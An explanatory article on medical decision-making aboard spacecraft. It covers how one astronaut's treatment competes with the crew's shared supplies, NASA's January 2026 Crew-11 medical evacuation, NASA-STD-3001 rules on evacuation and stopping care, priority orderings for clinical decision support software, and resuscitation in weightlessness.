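# Medical decisions on spacecraft: how rules and automated advisers weigh one patient against the whole crew

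## Why treating one astronaut can endanger the others

Treating one astronaut can leave the others worse off because everyone on a spacecraft shares the same medical supplies and air, and usually the same vehicle home. This has seldom mattered much in low Earth orbit, the region a few hundred kilometres up where nearly all crewed flights have taken place, because hospitals are only hours away. On a flight to Mars, they would be months or years away. Space agencies planning such flights have to decide, in their rules or in the software that advises the crew, how much one person's treatment may harm or endanger the rest.

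### Care in orbit today

Most of the medical expertise behind the International Space Station is on the ground. Each mission has a flight surgeon, the physician responsible for the crew's health, who works from mission control in Houston and holds a private medical conference with every crewmember each week (Russell, Burian and colleagues, 2023, *The value of a spaceflight clinical decision support system*). The flight surgeon can consult specialists in most branches of medicine. On board, one astronaut serves as crew medical officer. This is a physician if the crew includes one, but more often it is a non-physician with about 40 hours of medical training. Flight surgeons are already doctors when they start training, and *Surgery for interplanetary space missions* (Khanna, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that they need nearly 400 hours of classes and supervised work to qualify for the mission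 control console.

The medical officer can examine a patient, give drugs, run an ultrasound scan and deal with the first stages of an emergency. For anything harder, the plan is what Khanna and colleagues call "stabilize-and-evacuate". Some or all of the crew board a spacecraft already docked to the station and, in less than 24 hours, reach a facility that can resolve the condition (Levin, Steller and colleagues, 2023, *Enabling Human Space Exploration Missions Through Progressively Earth Independent Medical Operations (EIMO)*). NASA used this option in January 2026, when it brought a crew of four home early.

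The station also carries less medical equipment because its crew can leave easily. Planners of Space Station Freedom, the American project that later merged into the present station, wanted an onboard clinic with an operating table, theatre lighting and a full anaesthetic suite. Once the design included a guaranteed return vehicle, nobody built the clinic. The station's medical kit can be small because it has to keep a patient alive for only a day, and the next cargo ship can refill it.

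### What changes on the way to Mars

*Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions*, by McBrayer, Chai and Judd, calculates how long radio signals would take to travel between Earth and the crew on four possible Mars routes leaving in 2039. The one-way delay peaks at 21 to 22 minutes on all four, so a crewmember who asks Earth a question at the peak waits more than 40 minutes for the reply. Every route also includes two to three weeks when the Sun comes between the crew and Earth and disrupts contact.

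Even much shorter delays slow hands-on care. Yeam, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Communication delay increases procedure time and instructor task load during simulated suturing*, had a surgeon teach eight students to stitch a practice pad over a video link. With a four-second delay, about what a crew on the Moon might face, five stitches took an average of 1,471 seconds instead of 791. Raters who did not know which group they were watching gave the delayed students 4.6 points out of 8 and the others 6.0. The difference in scores was not statistically significant, but with only four students in each group, the trial could easily have missed a real difference.

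Longer delays rule out live coaching. In *Long round-trip time delay effects on performance of a simulated appendectomy task* (2024), Kamine, Siu and colleagues asked 12 emergency physicians to remove an appendix on a virtual-reality simulator. Half had a surgeon beside them, and half exchanged text messages with a surgeon after a delay of 210 seconds. The remote group worked more slowly and moved less efficiently. Seven months later, when both groups worked with a 240-second delay, the gap had largely closed. The remote group made critical errors in 50% of its trials, compared with 20% for the other group, but this difference was again not significant. These results are fairly encouraging for an operation that can wait a few minutes between steps, but they offer little help with a cardiac arrest at Mars, because the patient would have died or been revived before the flight surgeon heard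 about it.

The trip home also takes longer. On the most fuel-efficient routes, a crew that reaches Mars must wait 300 to 600 days for the planets to realign, then travel for another six to twelve months. High-energy routes cut the wait to between 30 and 50 days. Levin and colleagues conclude that evacuation could take as long as the mission itself and that resupply would be nearly impossible. The medical kit would have to cover years of illness and injury, but limits on mass, volume and power would leave less room for it than the station has for its kit.

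Some of the medicine would also expire during a long mission. *Expiration analysis of the International Space Station formulary for exploration mission planning* compares the labelled shelf lives of the station's 2023 medicines with a Mars mission of 24 to 36 months. Fourteen of the medicines would expire by month 24, and more than half (54) by month 36. A drug may still work past its expiration date, but the labelled shelf lives assume the original packaging, and the station's medicines are repackaged, which can shorten their shelf lives.

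*Cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) during spaceflight* (Hinkelbein, Kerkhoff and colleagues, 2020) uses the rate of medical emergencies in the general population, 0.06 per person per year. At that rate, a crew of six away for 2.74 years would expect almost exactly one emergency. The paper also cites a lower figure from a NASA model, 0.017 per person per year, which counts only incapacitation serious enough to require evacuation from low Earth orbit. At this lower rate, the same crew would have a bit less than a one-in-four chance of at least one such case.

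### How one patient's care can harm the rest

The most obvious conflict is over supplies. Doctors once found a blood clot in a neck vein of an astronaut on the space station, which had only a limited stock of the injectable blood thinner enoxaparin. According to UNC's *The ultimate telemedicine*, a clot specialist at the University of North Carolina helped NASA choose a dose that would treat the clot and still last until the next delivery. A cargo ship brought a different blood thinner, in tablet form, on day 43. A crew bound for Mars would get no deliveries, so every injection given to one patient would leave one fewer for a crewmate who developed a clot later. *Medical ethics of long-duration spaceflight* (Rajput, Mayor and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about antibiotics: treating one astronaut may use up the supply, with possibly fatal results in a later emergency. However, the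 patient needs the drug now, and the rest of the crew may never need it.

Giving one patient oxygen can also increase the fire risk for the whole crew. A very ill crewmember may need up to 15 litres of oxygen a minute, according to NASA's *Medical Oxygen*, and much of what flows to a mask leaks into the cabin. Ordinary air is about 21% oxygen, and NASA engineers have found that some materials that will not burn in it become flammable at just 23%. By a rough calculation, 15 litres a minute would raise the oxygen level from 21% to 23% in about 17 minutes in a sealed cabin of 10 cubic metres at sea-level pressure, if nothing removed the excess. Real spacecraft control their air, but the risk still limits treatment. *Early Systems Integration Strengthens Orion Medical Capabilities* (Haas, Van Velson and colleagues, 2022) describes how the designers of Orion, NASA's capsule for flights beyond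 low Earth orbit, had to balance medical oxygen against cabin pressure and flammability. How long a patient can stay on oxygen therefore depends partly on the fire risk to everyone else. NASA has been working on a concentrator that draws oxygen from the cabin air, so that treatment does not add any.

Treating one astronaut also takes up the caregiver's time, and a less skilled caregiver needs more of it. In *Time Cost of Provider Skill*, Levin, Siu and colleagues (2022) timed four doctors removing a foam appendix from a mannequin. An expert surgeon took 410 seconds on average. An emergency physician with four months of surgical training took 973, even with the surgeon giving guidance throughout. Across the tasks they compared, a novice needed roughly two and a half times as long as an expert. With only four participants, that ratio is a first estimate. The times also exclude preparation and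 recovery, which would probably take far longer than the operation.

A small crew can't easily spare hours like these. The Mars plan that McBrayer and colleagues used has four people, two of whom spend 30 days on the surface while the other two stay in orbit. If one of the pair on the surface falls seriously ill, the other must provide all the medical care there and keep the equipment running alone. For the northern landing site in their analysis, the orbiting ship would be in direct contact for just under eight hours at a time, with gaps of nearly 17 hours unless satellites relayed the signal.

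A patient's needs can also change the flight plan for everybody. In November 1985 the Soviet Union ended a mission to its Salyut 7 station because the commander, Vladimir Vasyutin, needed hospital treatment. His two healthy crewmates came home with him, leaving the station empty, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Cosmonaut Ill, Crew Returns From Space Lab*. Soviet engineers then considered postponing the launch of the next station, Mir, so that a new crew could finish the work on Salyut 7. Instead, they sent one crew to both stations in a single spacecraft, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Vasyutin's illness interrupted the crew's work, but nobody's life was at stake except perhaps his own. On today's station, evacuating one badly injured person would typically take half the crew away, according to *The evaluation and management of corneal penetrating and perforating injuries*.

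Leaving an astronaut untreated can also endanger the rest of the crew. Hinkelbein and colleagues warn that the person who becomes incapacitated may be the one with the most medical training, and Russell and colleagues expect cases in which the medical officer is the patient and novices have to provide the care. The patient may also be the only person who can land the spacecraft or repair its air supply. In such cases, the others have a strong interest in treatment, possibly stronger than the patient's own. Rajput and colleagues imagine an astronaut with a crushed limb who puts the rest of the team at risk by refusing an amputation for personal or cultural reasons.

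### Triage and the four principles

Triage means deciding who gets treated first, or at all, when care is scarce. The familiar setting is a disaster with many casualties and few doctors, where someone can examine each patient and compare their chances. A spacecraft may have just one patient, who competes for care with healthy crewmates whose claims depend on what might happen to them next month or next year.

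Whether this makes space a special case for ethics is debatable. According to *What Is Space Bioethics?*, the philosopher Konrad Szocik thinks it doesn't, because medical staff on Earth already cope with severe limits in submarines, polar stations, war zones and disasters.

The usual starting point in medical ethics is a set of four principles that the American ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress formulated. In the summary by Rajput and colleagues they are:

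- Respect for autonomy: respecting the decisions of people who are able to decide for themselves.
- Nonmaleficence: not causing harm.
- Beneficence: providing benefits, and weighing them against costs and possible harms.
- Justice: distributing benefits, risks and costs fairly.

In everyday practice, autonomy, beneficence and nonmaleficence chiefly concern the person being treated. Suppose an astronaut has a serious infection and the ship carries one course of the right antibiotic. Autonomy concerns whether the astronaut agrees to take it, beneficence whether it is likely to work, and nonmaleficence whether the side effects are acceptable. All three conditions can be met without anyone considering the rest of the crew. The principles can be stretched to include crewmates, since using up the drug might harm one of them and saving it might benefit one. But deciding whose benefit or harm should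 count for more is a question of fair distribution, which falls under the principle of justice.

Justice requires considering the rest of the crew, but it doesn't determine how much weight their claims should get. Rajput and colleagues distinguish equality, which divides a limited resource into equal parts, from equity, which divides it according to need. Neither helps much in allocating the antibiotic. Giving each of four people a quarter of a course might cure nobody. Dividing by need gives the whole course to the astronaut who is ill today, unless a crewmate's possible need next year also counts. If it does, somebody has to decide how heavily to discount a need that may never arise.

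### Software that advises the caregiver

A crew that couldn't reach the flight surgeon would depend more on what it has on board. One option is a clinical decision support system, software that gives a caregiver diagnoses, treatment options or guidance for a particular patient. Hospitals already use such systems to catch prescribing errors, interpret large amounts of data and suggest treatments. Russell and colleagues want a version for spacecraft that would also track the medical inventory, guide a beginner through a procedure and keep working when the link to Earth is down.

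The argument for automated medical advisers is that they could give a crew more medical skill. In a preliminary simulation of a 26-month mission, a crew with roughly the training of today's medical officers suffered up to three deaths. Raising the crew's skill to that of an experienced physician cut deaths by at least 34%. The simulation estimated the benefit of greater skill but did not test whether software could provide it.

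Russell and colleagues also describe how the system might respond when a piece of exercise equipment breaks and hits a crewmember in the chest. The software guides the medical officer through a heart tracing and a blood test for heart damage, and both are reassuring. It then advises against repeating the blood test, to save supplies. Half an hour later the patient is short of breath, and an ultrasound scan points to a collapsed lung, which a second blood test would not have revealed. Skipping the test did not harm this patient, but it meant accepting less certainty about one person's heart to save supplies that someone else might need. A designer would have had to decide before launch how much certainty to give up for those supplies.

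## The evacuation of Crew-11 in January 2026

People have lived on the International Space Station continuously since November 2000, and NASA has evacuated crew from it for medical reasons once. In January 2026 it brought home Mike Fincke, a 59-year-old astronaut on his fourth flight, along with his three healthy crewmates. Fincke commanded the station and belonged to Crew-11, which had launched on a SpaceX Crew Dragon capsule the previous August. The others were Zena Cardman of NASA, Kimiya Yui of Japan's space agency and Oleg Platonov of Russia's. Three more people, an American and two Russians, were also on board and had arrived together on a Soyuz.

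### From the first symptom to splashdown

On the evening of 7 January, Fincke was eating dinner after preparing for the next day's spacewalk when he suddenly couldn't talk. He felt no pain, the episode lasted about 20 minutes, and he was fine afterwards, he told Dunn (2026) in *He suddenly couldn't speak in space*. All six crewmates gathered around him within seconds and called the flight surgeons in Houston, who joined by video and talked the crew through the first tests. Fincke scanned his own heart with the station's ultrasound machine and saw no sign of a heart attack, according to WRTV's *No hospitals in space*. Other tests ruled out some other serious causes, but he said he had to return to Earth to rule out the rest.

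NASA postponed the spacewalk that day and announced shortly after midnight that it was considering an early return. By 5 pm on 8 January, Jared Isaacman, who had been NASA's administrator for three weeks, had decided to bring all of Crew-11 home (SpacePolicyOnline, *NASA DECIDES TO BRING CREW-11 HOME EARLY, BUT NOT AN EMERGENCY*, 2026).

*Prescriptions for space medicine*, in The Space Review, gives the fullest account of the reasons. NASA's chief health and medical officer, J.D. Polk, explained that the station lacked the equipment an emergency department would use to finish examining the patient. The patient was stable, but staying until the planned return in the second half of February would have meant a "lingering risk". Officials called the return a "controlled medical evacuation". In an emergency, the capsule could have left and landed within hours, probably without the usual recovery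 teams in place. Amit Kshatriya, the associate administrator, said that NASA would keep to its normal procedures because departing from them would add risk for the whole crew. In effect, NASA made the patient wait a week for his scans so that all four people could have an ordinary landing, which it could do only because he was stable.

The capsule undocked on 14 January and splashed down off San Diego early the next morning. Fincke had scans within hours, according to Smithsonian magazine's *An Astronaut’s Sudden Inability to Speak Prompted the ISS’s First Medical Evacuation*. Caracol Radio's *Mike Fincke, astronauta retirado de la NASA* (2026) reported that a CT scan and an MRI showed no serious problem.

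Nobody has found the cause. In March, Fincke told NBC News that he had not had a stroke or a heart attack and was almost certain that spaceflight had caused the episode. NASA was then searching other astronauts' records for similar episodes. Farhan Asrar, a medical professor at the University of Toronto, suggested that shifting body fluids could trigger a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain that usually does no permanent damage. NBC Palm Springs' *NASA Astronaut's Unexplained Speech Loss Sparks New Deep-Space Medical Dilemmas* (2026) presents this only as a possibility. In August, when Fincke left NASA, he told Caracol Radio that doctors still did not know what had happened.

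### Why four people came home

The station had no spare capsule. Scientific American's *In Unprecedented Move, NASA to Rush Astronauts Home after Medical Incident* explains that a Crew Dragon is both its crew's ride home and their lifeboat, and that NASA prefers never to have astronauts in orbit without one. If Fincke had left with one companion, the other two would have had no seat in an evacuation for a fire, an air leak or another illness until the next capsule arrived. NASA therefore brought all four home, partly to protect the three who were healthy.

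The evacuation gave Fincke access to better tests more than a month early. The results were reassuring and, as far as is publicly known, did not lead to any treatment. They don't show that the evacuation was a mistake, because on 8 January NASA had a patient who had suddenly lost his speech for an unknown reason, and a second episode might have been worse or have happened during the trip home. There was a case for waiting, since he had recovered and had only a few weeks left in orbit, but the short time remaining also meant that leaving early would shorten the mission only slightly.

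Cardman, Yui and Platonov lost more than a month in space, and Cardman lost what would have been her first spacewalk. Their physical risk hardly changed, because they would otherwise have re-entered later in the same capsule with the same procedures.

The evacuation increased the risks for the three who stayed. Chris Williams was the only American left on a station that normally has a crew of seven. At least one American and one Russian must be on board because the two countries' sections depend on each other, so NASA and the Russian agency Roscosmos put a member of the other country's corps on every launch in case one crew has to leave early. Kshatriya expected no trouble, since Williams had trained for every task and controllers on the ground would help him. However, the Russians had received less training on the American section in recent years than their predecessors. The three also had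 only one vehicle, so if one of them had needed to go home, all would have had to leave, and the station would have been empty.

That period lasted 31 days. Crew-12 launched on 13 February, two days earlier than planned, and docked the next day, according to Wattles's *NASA astronaut Mike Fincke leaves agency months after medical emergency in space*. The programme lost roughly 120 days of crew time because four people were missing, as well as the usual handover between crews. It postponed two spacewalks, which Fincke called important but not urgent at the news conference covered in SpacePolicyOnline's *Crew-11 Enthusiastic Despite Early Return* (2026). Williams and a member of Crew-12 carried out the first in March. Crew-11 had already spent nearly 900 hours on about 140 experiments, according to Tingley's *'This is NASA at its finest'* (2026), and Fincke expected the unfinished ones to be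 finished late rather than fail.

Isaacman, advised by Polk, put one astronaut's health ahead of a month of work by four people. The evacuation put none of the other six crew members in serious danger, so he did not have to weigh that astronaut's health against their lives.

### Keeping the patient's identity secret

NASA has long withheld its astronauts' medical details, and this time it also tried to hide which of the four crew members was ill. It switched off the station's public audio feeds on 7 January. After splashdown, all four spent the night in hospital so that nobody could pick out the patient, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Mike Fincke Shares More About His Medical Event* (2026), although only one of them needed a hospital bed.

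The secrecy also exposed the rest of the crew to speculation. Before the feeds went silent, listeners had heard Yui ask for a private medical conference, and they could not tell whether it was for him or a crewmate. On 25 February, NASA (2026) published a statement in which Fincke identified himself as the patient. He told Dunn he did this to end the guessing. He still gave few details, because NASA wanted other astronauts to trust that it would protect their medical privacy if something happened to them.

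That reason also matters for the crew's safety, since an astronaut who expects publicity might keep quiet about a symptom that crewmates need to know about. But the policy makes the decision hard for outsiders to judge. CNN's *Astronaut whose medical issue prompted NASA’s first early return from the ISS* reported in February that it was still unclear whether the event had been life-threatening, or what Fincke's crewmates had done to help him.

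### One evacuation where the models predicted eight

At the January briefing, Polk said that many of NASA's models had predicted a medical evacuation about every three years. These were Monte Carlo models, which simulate a mission many times with random illnesses and injuries and count the outcomes. At that rate, the station should have had about eight evacuations in 25 years, but it had only one.

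If evacuations happened at random at an average of one every three years, the chance of seeing no more than one in 25 years would be about 0.2%. So the models' estimates were probably too high, at least as predictions of what NASA would do. Carefully screened astronauts may become seriously ill less often than the models predicted, or the crew and flight surgeons may be able to treat more in orbit. NASA may also have kept patients on board whom the models would have counted as evacuated.

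The true rate is much harder to estimate from one event. Standard statistical methods give a 95% range from one evacuation every four and a half years to one in about a thousand years. The lower NASA figure that Hinkelbein and colleagues cite fits the record much better. At that rate, a crew of six would need an evacuation about once every ten years on average. This comparison is rough because the size of the station's crew has varied.

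The evacuation record also doesn't measure how often astronauts fall seriously ill, because a sick astronaut leaves early only if someone decides to send them home. A Mars crew would face the same illnesses but couldn't leave, so the station's low number of evacuations is only weak evidence that such a crew would stay healthy.

### Earlier patients who left, and one who stayed

The Soviet Union had evacuated cosmonauts three times before, and *A qualitative investigation of space exploration medical evacuation risks* (Almand, Ko and colleagues, 2023) reviews all three. Vladimir Vasyutin's return from Salyut 7 in 1985 shortened his crewmates' mission much more than Fincke's shortened Crew-11's. Vasyutin fell ill soon after reaching the station and could not do his job as commander. He had pain and a fever of up to 40 °C, probably from an infected prostate. The crew had expected to stay for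 216 days but landed after 65, and Vasyutin spent the next month in hospital. But he needed treatment much more clearly than Fincke did, and if he had stayed in orbit, the other two would have had to care for him while doing his work.

When Aleksandr Laveykin developed an irregular heartbeat on the Mir station in 1987, Soviet controllers avoided ending the whole mission by sending him home on a visiting flight that had brought up his replacement. One patient can return without the rest of the crew if a vehicle and a substitute are on their way. The 1976 evacuation of Salyut 5 shows the danger of changing the schedule. After smelling what were apparently nitric acid fumes, the crew came down five days early in strong winds, the braking rockets fired unevenly, and the capsule landed hard at night. NASA kept to normal procedures for Crew-11 to avoid this kind of risk.

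The astronaut with a blood clot in a neck vein stayed on the station and was treated there for more than 90 days, according to UNC. Such a clot can be dangerous, arguably more so than Fincke's 20-minute episode, which had already passed. But doctors knew what was wrong, could follow the clot by ultrasound, and had a drug for it that a cargo ship could resupply. For Fincke they had no diagnosis, and the equipment that might have provided one was on the ground. The two decisions seem to have depended less on how ill the patient was than on whether the station had what the patient needed. NASA is still studying clots in flight, and expert panels reviewed the risk in April and September 2026, according to NASA's *Risks of Decompression Sickness and Venous Thromboembolism during Spaceflight* (2026).

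### What evacuation decisions turn on

Almand and colleagues wanted to know what planners should weigh before they evacuate someone from the Moon or Mars. They interviewed 20 people who had experience of medical care and evacuation in spaceflight, polar research, submarines, civilian diving operations, combat or mountaineering. From more than 22 hours of recordings, they drew 18 themes. Nine of these matter most at the moment of decision:

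- the patient
- the rest of the crew
- the person giving care
- the mission
- the supplies and staff available
- the time available
- the surroundings
- the way the evacuation would be carried out
- the experience of those involved

The other nine, such as training, communication and politics, mostly shape those risks beforehand.

The study treats the patient and the crew as separate considerations, and its interviewees disagreed about which comes first. One said the casualty's condition "dictates everything", while another view was that the needs of the many outweigh those of the few. Caregivers were supposed to put the patient first, but some interviewees saw the caregiver as an asset to protect, often ahead of the patient. The study also reports a perception that flight surgeons have two patients, the main one being the national space programme. Most interviewees ranked the mission below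 the people on it, but the study also records the view that some missions, including a human flight to Mars, take priority over the crew from launch.

Almand and colleagues suggest that planners could score each phase of a mission on the main themes and weight the themes according to "some broader institutional guidance", but they don't propose any weights. Their work is a list of considerations drawn from a small group that included many people the researchers already knew, and it does not represent NASA's official position.

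Nearly all the main considerations favoured bringing Crew-11 home early. The patient was stable, which gave NASA time to prepare. A capsule was docked, the crew had trained to fly it home, and the mission was almost over. NASA's process also matched the interviewees' description, in which doctors advise, managers on the ground usually have the last word, and the decision moves up the hierarchy if there is time. Several interviewees thought the patient should also have a vote. Officials at the briefing did not discuss Fincke's wishes, but three days later, before the public knew he was the patient, he wrote on LinkedIn that the early return was "the right call".

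### The same event on a ship bound for Mars

If Fincke had lost his speech on a ship near Mars, at a time when a message took more than 20 minutes to reach Earth, he would probably have been talking again before a flight surgeon knew that anything was wrong. The surgeon's first advice would have taken more than 20 minutes to get back to the ship.

If the ship carried an ultrasound machine, the crew could still have used it to check his heart and look for blockages in his neck arteries. Like NASA on 8 January, they would then have had a patient who felt well and a list of causes they couldn't rule out. The remaining risk would have lasted until February at the latest on the station, but could last for years on the way to Mars.

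Isaacman did not think a doctor on the station would have changed anything, which is plausible because the station lacked a scanner and reaching one took a week. He told CNN that medical professionals would be "additive" on Mars missions, Mint reported. Polk said NASA was looking at AI, among other technologies, to support crews on the Moon and Mars. A doctor or a good program might interpret the available tests better, but neither could replace a brain scan.

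The crew and the flight surgeons would then have to decide whether to treat him without a diagnosis. If a small clot had briefly cut off blood to part of his brain, drugs that prevent clotting could lower the risk of a stroke. Doctors on Earth would normally scan the brain first, because the same drugs can make bleeding worse. The crew couldn't do a scan on the ship, and every dose they gave him would leave less for a crewmate who might need it later. This decision could at least wait 40 minutes for an opinion from Houston.

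They would also have to decide what work he could safely do. Fincke fell ill the evening before a spacewalk. If he had fallen ill a day later, Cardman would have been outside with a partner who could not tell her what was wrong. On the station, NASA could cancel the spacewalk and have other people do it two months later. A Mars crew of four might have an urgent repair to make and nobody to replace him. Leaving him inside could delay the repair or put a less skilled person on it, while sending him out would make his partner responsible for getting him back if he fell ill again.

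## What NASA's rules put first, and when they allow treatment to stop

A crew making these decisions near Mars would work under medical rules that NASA approved long before launch. NASA (2023) sets them out in *NASA-STD-3001, Volume 1, Revision C*, its standard for crew health. This revision, signed in September 2023, is still the version on NASA's standards website.

### Binding requirements and the guidance beneath them

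Each requirement in the standard is a numbered sentence containing the word "shall". Under most of them NASA prints a rationale in italics, which explains the requirement but isn't binding. Four requirements deal with patients whom the crew can't cure with what it has on board. Every NASA spaceflight programme must provide:

- evacuation to a place with better medical care, for illnesses and injuries that the crew can't treat where it is (V1 3007)
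- plans and vehicles to take a severely ill or injured crewmember to a suitable medical facility (V1 3008)
- comfort care for a crewmember who can't survive, when supplies have run out or there is no timely way home (V1 3009)
- criteria for termination of care, ready before the flight (V1 3010)

Termination of care means stopping treatment meant to save a patient and giving comfort care instead.

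NASA discusses whose interests come first only in the rationales for these four requirements, so a programme could meet all four without ranking the patient against the crew, the vehicle or the mission.

The binding part also allows exceptions, although Polk (2024) used the wording of V1 3008 as an example of a rule that is "not optional". A programme can ask to change a requirement or be excused from it, and the chief health and medical officer or a delegate can approve the request. NASA can also agree that a requirement doesn't apply to a particular mission, for instance because of the mission's destination or the time needed to reach medical care on Earth.

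A Mars mission would probably need an exception of this kind for evacuation. *Medical System Concept of Operations for Mars Exploration Mission-11* (Urbina, 2019) describes medical care for up to four people flying to Mars orbit and back. The plan includes no emergency evacuation from when the ship leaves the Moon's vicinity until it returns there, typically two to three years later.

NASA acknowledges in the rationale to V1 3007 that a return to Earth may be impossible or take too long to help. It suggests that the crew might instead move the patient to a better-equipped ship or base nearby. That could help an astronaut injured on the Martian surface if the ship in orbit had a better clinic, but it wouldn't help someone who fell ill on that ship.

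### What care a mission has to offer

Earlier versions of the standard sorted missions into levels of care. In Urbina's summary, Level I covered first aid, basic life support and care for space motion sickness. Each higher level added capabilities such as diagnosis, trauma care, medical imaging and limited surgery. Level V, for Mars missions, required a crewmember with a physician's training to direct all care during the flight. Flight surgeons on the ground would act as consultants, a large change from their role for the space station, where they direct the crew's care.

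In *Autonomous Medical Care for Exploration Class Space Missions* (2008), Hamilton and colleagues explained that the approach used on the station could still work on the Moon, but not on the way to Mars. A patient on the Moon would need only four or five more days to reach a hospital than a patient in low Earth orbit.

NASA dropped the levels in Revision B (January 2022). Each programme must now work out its own medical capabilities from inputs that include the estimated probability of each condition, the needs of individual crewmembers, the judgment of flight surgeons and the limits of the vehicle. This should fit the supplies to the mission better than five fixed packages could.

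Neither system determines who gets a scarce drug once the crew is in flight, but the choice of supplies settles some cases in advance. NASA notes in the rationale to V1 3009 that a crewmember may develop a condition for which the programme packed no treatment, because planners thought it unlikely or too demanding to treat in space. That patient would get comfort care even if everyone on board wanted to put them first.

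The standard also requires care to follow current medical practice in the United States and partner countries, "with limitations as imposed by mission constraints". Those constraints presumably include a shortage of supplies, which would let a crew give less care than a hospital would. But NASA doesn't explain how much less, or whether a shortage that might arise next year counts.

### Life before the mission

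Of the four rationales, the one for V1 3007 comes closest to a ranking. In it, NASA assumes "a guiding philosophy that preservation of life supersedes preservation of the mission" and concludes that an illness too severe to treat on board will require the crew to abort the mission and return the patient to Earth. The decision to bring Crew-11 home early was consistent with this.

The principle of putting life before the mission works well when saving a patient means losing work, but a crew can't use it to decide what to do when the return itself puts the others in danger. They might, for example, have to choose between a dangerous landing like the one from Salyut 5 in 1976 and a week's delay that might kill the patient.

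### When treatment may stop

Comfort care under V1 3009 can include long-acting painkillers, sedation, anti-nausea drugs, extra oxygen, and psychological support for both the patient and the crew. NASA lists severe burns, head injuries, radiation sickness and sepsis among the conditions most likely to require it. Some of this care uses the same supplies as treatment. A dying patient may need oxygen and strong painkillers for days, so switching to comfort care doesn't necessarily save those supplies for the rest of the crew.

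The threshold in V1 3009 is high, since someone must have determined that the patient's survival is "impossible". NASA doesn't specify who makes that judgment or how certain they must be. If "impossible" is taken literally, a patient with a 5% chance of living would not meet the threshold.

V1 3010 is a single sentence. It requires each programme to have criteria for terminating care before flight, but it doesn't supply any. In the rationale, NASA gives three reasons why a crew might have to withdraw treatment:

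- The situation is extremely futile.
- The crew has used up all the relevant medical resources.
- Continuing futile measures would completely deplete those resources and could endanger the remaining crew, if the mission can't be aborted and the crew will need the supplies later.

Under the third reason, the survival of the remaining crew may justify stopping treatment, but only when the treatment is already futile. This leaves out the hardest case, in which treatment would probably save the patient but use up something the others may need to survive. For example, giving an infected astronaut the ship's only course of an antibiotic isn't futile if the drug is likely to work. NASA's rationale doesn't support withholding the drug then, but V1 3010 doesn't prevent a programme from writing a criterion that would allow it.

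NASA is much clearer about what comes first after a crewmember has died. Bringing the body home is a high priority, but it must not jeopardise the survivors' safe return or psychological wellbeing. The crew may have to collect forensic samples, but must stop if a surviving crewmember is unfit or unwilling to continue. Apollo astronauts similarly advised that future lunar crews should be prepared to leave a dead crewmate behind, according to *Operational Considerations for Crew Fatality on the International Space Station* (Stepaniak, Blue and colleagues, 2023). These priorities are easier to set because putting the survivors first can no longer reduce the dead crewmember's chance of survival.

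### Why the vehicle can come before the crew

A more explicit ranking comes from Hamilton and colleagues. Garcia-Gomez (2021), in *Basic principles and concept design of a real-time clinical decision support system*, reports that they compiled a list of mission priorities from NASA's medical standards. In descending order, the priorities are:

1. survival of the vehicle
2. health and safety of the crew
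3. success of the mission
4. success of the payload, meaning the experiments or cargo on board

Garcia-Gomez proposes that any software advising a crew in a medical emergency follow this order, or a refined version of it. The order doesn't appear in the four requirements above or in their rationales, so it would be wrong to treat it as a binding part of Revision C.

Ranking the vehicle above the crew is consistent with putting life before the mission, because the vehicle and the mission are separate items on the list and the crew ranks above the mission. The vehicle comes first because nobody on a ship between planets can live without it. Suppose a medical officer is treating a patient when an alarm signals an air leak that only the officer can reach in time. Going to seal the leak puts the vehicle first, but it is also the patient's only chance of survival, since everyone would die if the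 cabin lost its air.

This justification holds only while the crew depends on the vehicle. People on a space station can leave in a docked capsule, so the station could be lost without anyone dying. In 1985 the Soviet Union left Salyut 7 empty to get Vladimir Vasyutin to a hospital. A strict reading of the order might have required someone to stay and look after the station if "vehicle" meant the station, but there would have been no conflict if it meant the capsule that brought the crew home. Anyone applying the order to a mission with several spacecraft would have to specify which one comes first, and that might change during the flight.

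The order also doesn't specify how large a threat to the vehicle has to be before it outweighs a patient's life. For example, giving a patient oxygen slightly increases the risk of fire. If any increase counted as a threat to the vehicle, the crew could never give oxygen.

### The crew as a single item

The biggest gap is in the second item. "Health and safety of the crew" covers both the patient and everyone else on board, so the order of the list can't settle a conflict between them. When the crew is deciding whether to use its last course of an antibiotic, the vehicle may be equally safe either way, and the mission and payload rank lower. The decision then falls entirely within the second item, and the list has no rule for weighing the health of four people against one another.

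The missing rule could determine whether a patient is treated. Say a patient has a 20% chance of surviving without a scarce drug and a 70% chance with it, but using up the drug would add ten percentage points to each of three crewmates' risk of dying later in the mission. On average, treatment would save 0.5 lives and lead to 0.3 extra deaths among the crewmates, so the patient would get the drug under a rule that maximises the expected number of survivors. If the added risk were 20 points each, treatment would lead to 0.6 extra deaths, and the crew would save the drug under the same rule. Under a rule that protects the person in the greatest danger, the patient could get the drug in both cases. Both rules are compatible with ranking crew health and safety second.

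The order can also implicitly favour some crewmembers over others. If the patient is the only person who can land the ship, treatment protects the vehicle, which is the top priority. If the patient is a geologist with no part in flying or repairing the ship, treatment counts only as protecting crew health. Two people with the same illness and the same chance of recovery could therefore have different claims on the same drug. A crew might accept this, even though it would mean valuing people partly for their jobs, because saving the pilot may be the only way to save everyone.

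NASA already considers those jobs when it decides who can fly. In the rationale for V1 3001, which covers medical selection, it notes that the extent of screening may depend on how critical a crewmember's functions are, such as piloting or spacewalks. Screening a pilot more strictly is much easier to defend than giving the pilot better treatment, because it takes nothing away from a crewmate who is already ill.

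### Resuscitation in weightlessness

Cardiac arrest is a useful test of these rules because the crew has to act within seconds and the patient will probably die. Hinkelbein and colleagues wrote the 2020 guideline on resuscitation in space for a German and a European society of aerospace medicine. Nobody has ever needed it, because the only cardiac arrests in space so far happened in accidents that destroyed the spacecraft and killed everyone on board. Its evidence therefore comes from studies on the ground, underwater and on aircraft flights that produce about 20 seconds of weightlessness at a time.

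The first difficulty is that a rescuer who pushes on a floating patient's chest drifts away. Hinkelbein and colleagues recommend that the first rescuer put one leg over the patient's shoulder and the other around the torso, then lock both ankles behind the patient's back. A third person can then tow the pair to the medical equipment while compressions continue. Once the crew has strapped the patient down, the rescuer should brace both feet against the opposite wall and push with the legs. In tests, this second method produced compressions averaging about 45 millimetres deep, slightly less than the 50 to 60 millimetres that European guidelines recommend.

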